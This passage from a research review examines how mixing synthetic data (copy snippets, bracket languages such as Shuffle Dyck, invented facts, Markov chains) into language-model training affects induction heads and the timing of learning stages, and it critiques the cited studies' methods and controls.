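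The 50% figure overstates the synthetic share of the data. A snippet has about 41 tokens, while a text sequence can have up to 1,024. If snippets share sequences with full-length text, they make up only about 1% of all tokens over the whole run. If each snippet instead takes up its own padded sequence, the snippets displace about a fifth of the text. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the lost text may explain part of their results.

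The added snippets had little effect on standard benchmarks, where the model sees a few worked examples before each question. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a list, the largest model did best when trained on text alone. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting text. Forward copies raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.17 nats in the smallest model and 0.06 nats in the largest.

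The snippets' effect on the heads depended on model size. At the two smaller sizes, snippets produced slightly more heads with positive induction scores, and the strongest ones appeared in earlier layers. At the largest size, the text-only model had 12 such heads, while the model trained on forward copies had 6. The paper's claim that snippets "reliably" increase induction activity therefore seems too strong.

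To test how much the models relied on these heads, Sabry and Belz removed the highest-scoring induction heads in every layer. The table shows the change in performance on the simpler tasks, with the effect of removing an equal number of random heads in brackets.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
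| Forward copies | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| Backward copies | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| Both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

Removing induction heads hurt the text-only models most at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets spread copying over more heads, so others can still copy when the best ones are removed. The results for the smallest model are hard to interpret, since removing random heads improved the text-only version by 17%. The largest model provides better evidence, because removing random heads had much smaller effects there.

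These results don't show when the induction heads formed. Sabry and Belz measured the scores only at the final checkpoint, and when they say the heads emerge "earlier", they mean in earlier layers. They put most of the snippets early in training because they expected induction heads to need many billions of tokens. But for their batches of 64 sequences, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that the heads form after about 1,700 steps, or 110 million tokens. At that point the smallest model is only 4% of the way through training, and the program would have inserted about 8% of the snippets. If the formula is roughly right for these models, more than 90% of the snippets came after text alone would have produced the heads.

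Scores for backward copying were near zero at the final checkpoint, even in models that trained on backward-copy snippets. That checkpoint also doesn't show whether these models never formed a head for the task or formed one and lost it as the snippets became rarer.

### Formal languages before text

Another option is to train on the artificial source first and switch to text later. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) did this with formal languages in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. One of these languages produces correctly nested brackets of 64 types, such as ( [ ] ). Another, *Shuffle Dyck*, also requires every opening bracket to have a matching closing one, but lets pairs cross, as in ( [ ) ]. A third repeats a random string exactly.

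A 160-million-parameter model was trained on each source for 500 to 4,000 steps and then on web text for 10,000 steps. Shuffle Dyck helped most, and 500 steps were enough. Nested brackets worked best with about 1,000 steps, and training on them for longer made the model worse at predicting text. The copying source didn't help at any duration, and sequences of random numbers were harmful. In a 1-billion-parameter model, about 30 million tokens of Shuffle Dyck reduced the total tokens needed to reach a given loss on text from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion.

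To find out what made Shuffle Dyck useful, the researchers fitted unigram, bigram and trigram models to it and trained networks on sequences generated from those models. All three kinds of sequence were less useful than Shuffle Dyck itself. Unigram sequences were the worst, followed by bigram and then trigram sequences. The benefit for text therefore depends partly on structure that a trigram model can't capture. The comparison also provides a possible test of learning stages. If training on Shuffle Dyck stops while a network is in the bigram stage, the benefit should resemble that from bigram sequences.

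Some of the circuits seem to survive the switch to text. After the formal training, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for Shuffle Dyck. After the training on text, they kept only these heads and compared the network with versions that kept the other half or a random half. The network with the Shuffle Dyck heads was better than the others at predicting text and judging grammar. However, the random halves matched only the total number of heads, not the number in each layer. Part of the advantage could therefore come from the chosen heads being concentrated in particularly important layers. Random choices with the same number of heads in each layer would control for this.

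The formal phase contains no text, so any measurement of when a network learns Shuffle Dyck in that phase applies only to learning it in isolation. The experiment shows that training on a synthetic source first can change how quickly a network later learns from text. Hu and colleagues did not test mixing synthetic sequences with text.

### Introducing new facts at a chosen step

A literature search found no training run that introduces Markov chains or a probabilistic grammar into text at a chosen step and then dates the stages of learning. The closest experiment uses invented facts. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) arranges eight invented entities in a three-level tree, where entities in the same branch share properties. All the names and properties are invented words, so the models can't have been trained on them before.

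In one study, Pythia and OLMo 2 models resumed training from saved checkpoints. For the first 5,000 steps, each batch contained 28 sequences of text and four of invented facts, which made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. Training then continued for another 5,000 steps without the facts.

The test measured whether a model used the tree. The training data gave one entity an extra property but never mentioned it for the entity's closest relative. If the model has learned the categories, it should extend this property to the relative more readily than it extends the properties of more distant entities. Sobotka and colleagues call this "property induction", which is unrelated to induction heads. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the difference appeared as training progressed. It disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties that define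 the categories.

Models that had trained longer on text before the facts were introduced generally made more use of the categories after the same number of steps with the facts. This is evidence that text can prepare a network to learn from a new source. But the researchers compared how much the models used the categories near the end of the 5,000 steps, so the result doesn't show when the models began to use them.

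Larger models used the categories less. They memorised the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this reduced the pressure to learn the shared structure. The same may have happened in Park and colleagues' experiments, where a wider network needed 16 times as many Markov chains before it used a general method.

The models gradually forgot the categories once the training data no longer contained the facts. A network that learns a source and then returns to training on text alone can therefore show little sign of the source at the final checkpoint.

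### First exposure and first competence

When a source enters the training data partway through training, the step of its *first exposure* is known. *First competence* is the step at which the model's behaviour first shows a chosen stage, such as the bigram stage. It can be counted from the start of training or from first exposure. The two counts are the same when the model trains only on the source, because exposure begins at step 0, but they can differ greatly when the source is mixed into text.

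A network can even be competent at a synthetic task before its first exposure to it. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested fully trained language models on artificial sequences with several levels of structure in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. For example, the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" might recur in random order. After c, the next token depends on which block the c belongs to, so an attention head that attends equally to everything that has followed c won't predict well.

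Three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict such sequences from the context, although the tokens were random and looked nothing like language. Within the sequence, some of their induction heads learned to attend to successors from the right kind of block. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance, while removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. If researchers added these sequences to the training data of such a model, it would already have the circuit before training on them.

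A text-only copy of the run is therefore an essential control. Researchers would test both networks on the source at every checkpoint and count only the difference between their results as learning from the source. They should also introduce the source at several steps while keeping the learning rate the same, because the learning rate changes over time in most runs.

If training on text doesn't build the circuit, mixing the synthetic source with text usually delays the circuit's formation. Suppose a network reaches a stage after 6.4 million tokens when trained on the source alone. If the source instead makes up 2% of each 65,536-token batch, the network takes about 4,900 steps just to receive that many source tokens.

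The actual delay also depends on how the text affects the weights involved. In Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's estimate for the Adam optimiser, learning time is proportional to σ/|μ|, where μ is the mean of a weight's gradient and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the source makes up a share ρ of the training examples:

- If only the source affects a weight, μ shrinks in proportion to ρ and σ in proportion to √ρ. Learning takes 1/√ρ times as many steps, or about 7 times as many for a share of 2%.
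- If text also affects the weight but pushes it in no consistent direction, μ still shrinks in proportion to ρ, but σ stays roughly the same. Learning takes 1/ρ times as many steps, or 50 times as many.
- If text pushes the weight in the same direction as the source, it adds to μ, and the network may need far fewer source tokens than it would on the source alone.

These estimates are rough because the original formula describes a simple table of token pairs. But they show why a single correction factor wouldn't convert learning times measured on a synthetic source alone into learning times when that source is mixed with text. A previous-token head that also helps with text could form early, while a table of transition probabilities that only the source uses could take much longer to learn.

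Competition for capacity might also change the order of the stages. If text takes up part of a network's capacity, the network might keep estimating transitions from the context when it would otherwise have memorised the set of Markov chains. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Mixing can also add a stage at the start of training. On a two-state chain alone, uniform guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats per token. If the chain's two tokens belong to a vocabulary of 50,257, the loss is 10.8 nats. The network must first learn to recognise that a sequence comes from the chain and rule out all the other tokens. Starting each synthetic sequence with a special marker would make this easier, but the network would still need some training to learn what the marker means.

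Researchers can still use the reference losses if they measure the network's loss only on tokens from the synthetic source. If those tokens made up 2% of the training text, averaging the loss over all tokens would shrink the second drop on random two-state chains from about 0.08 to 0.0016 nats.
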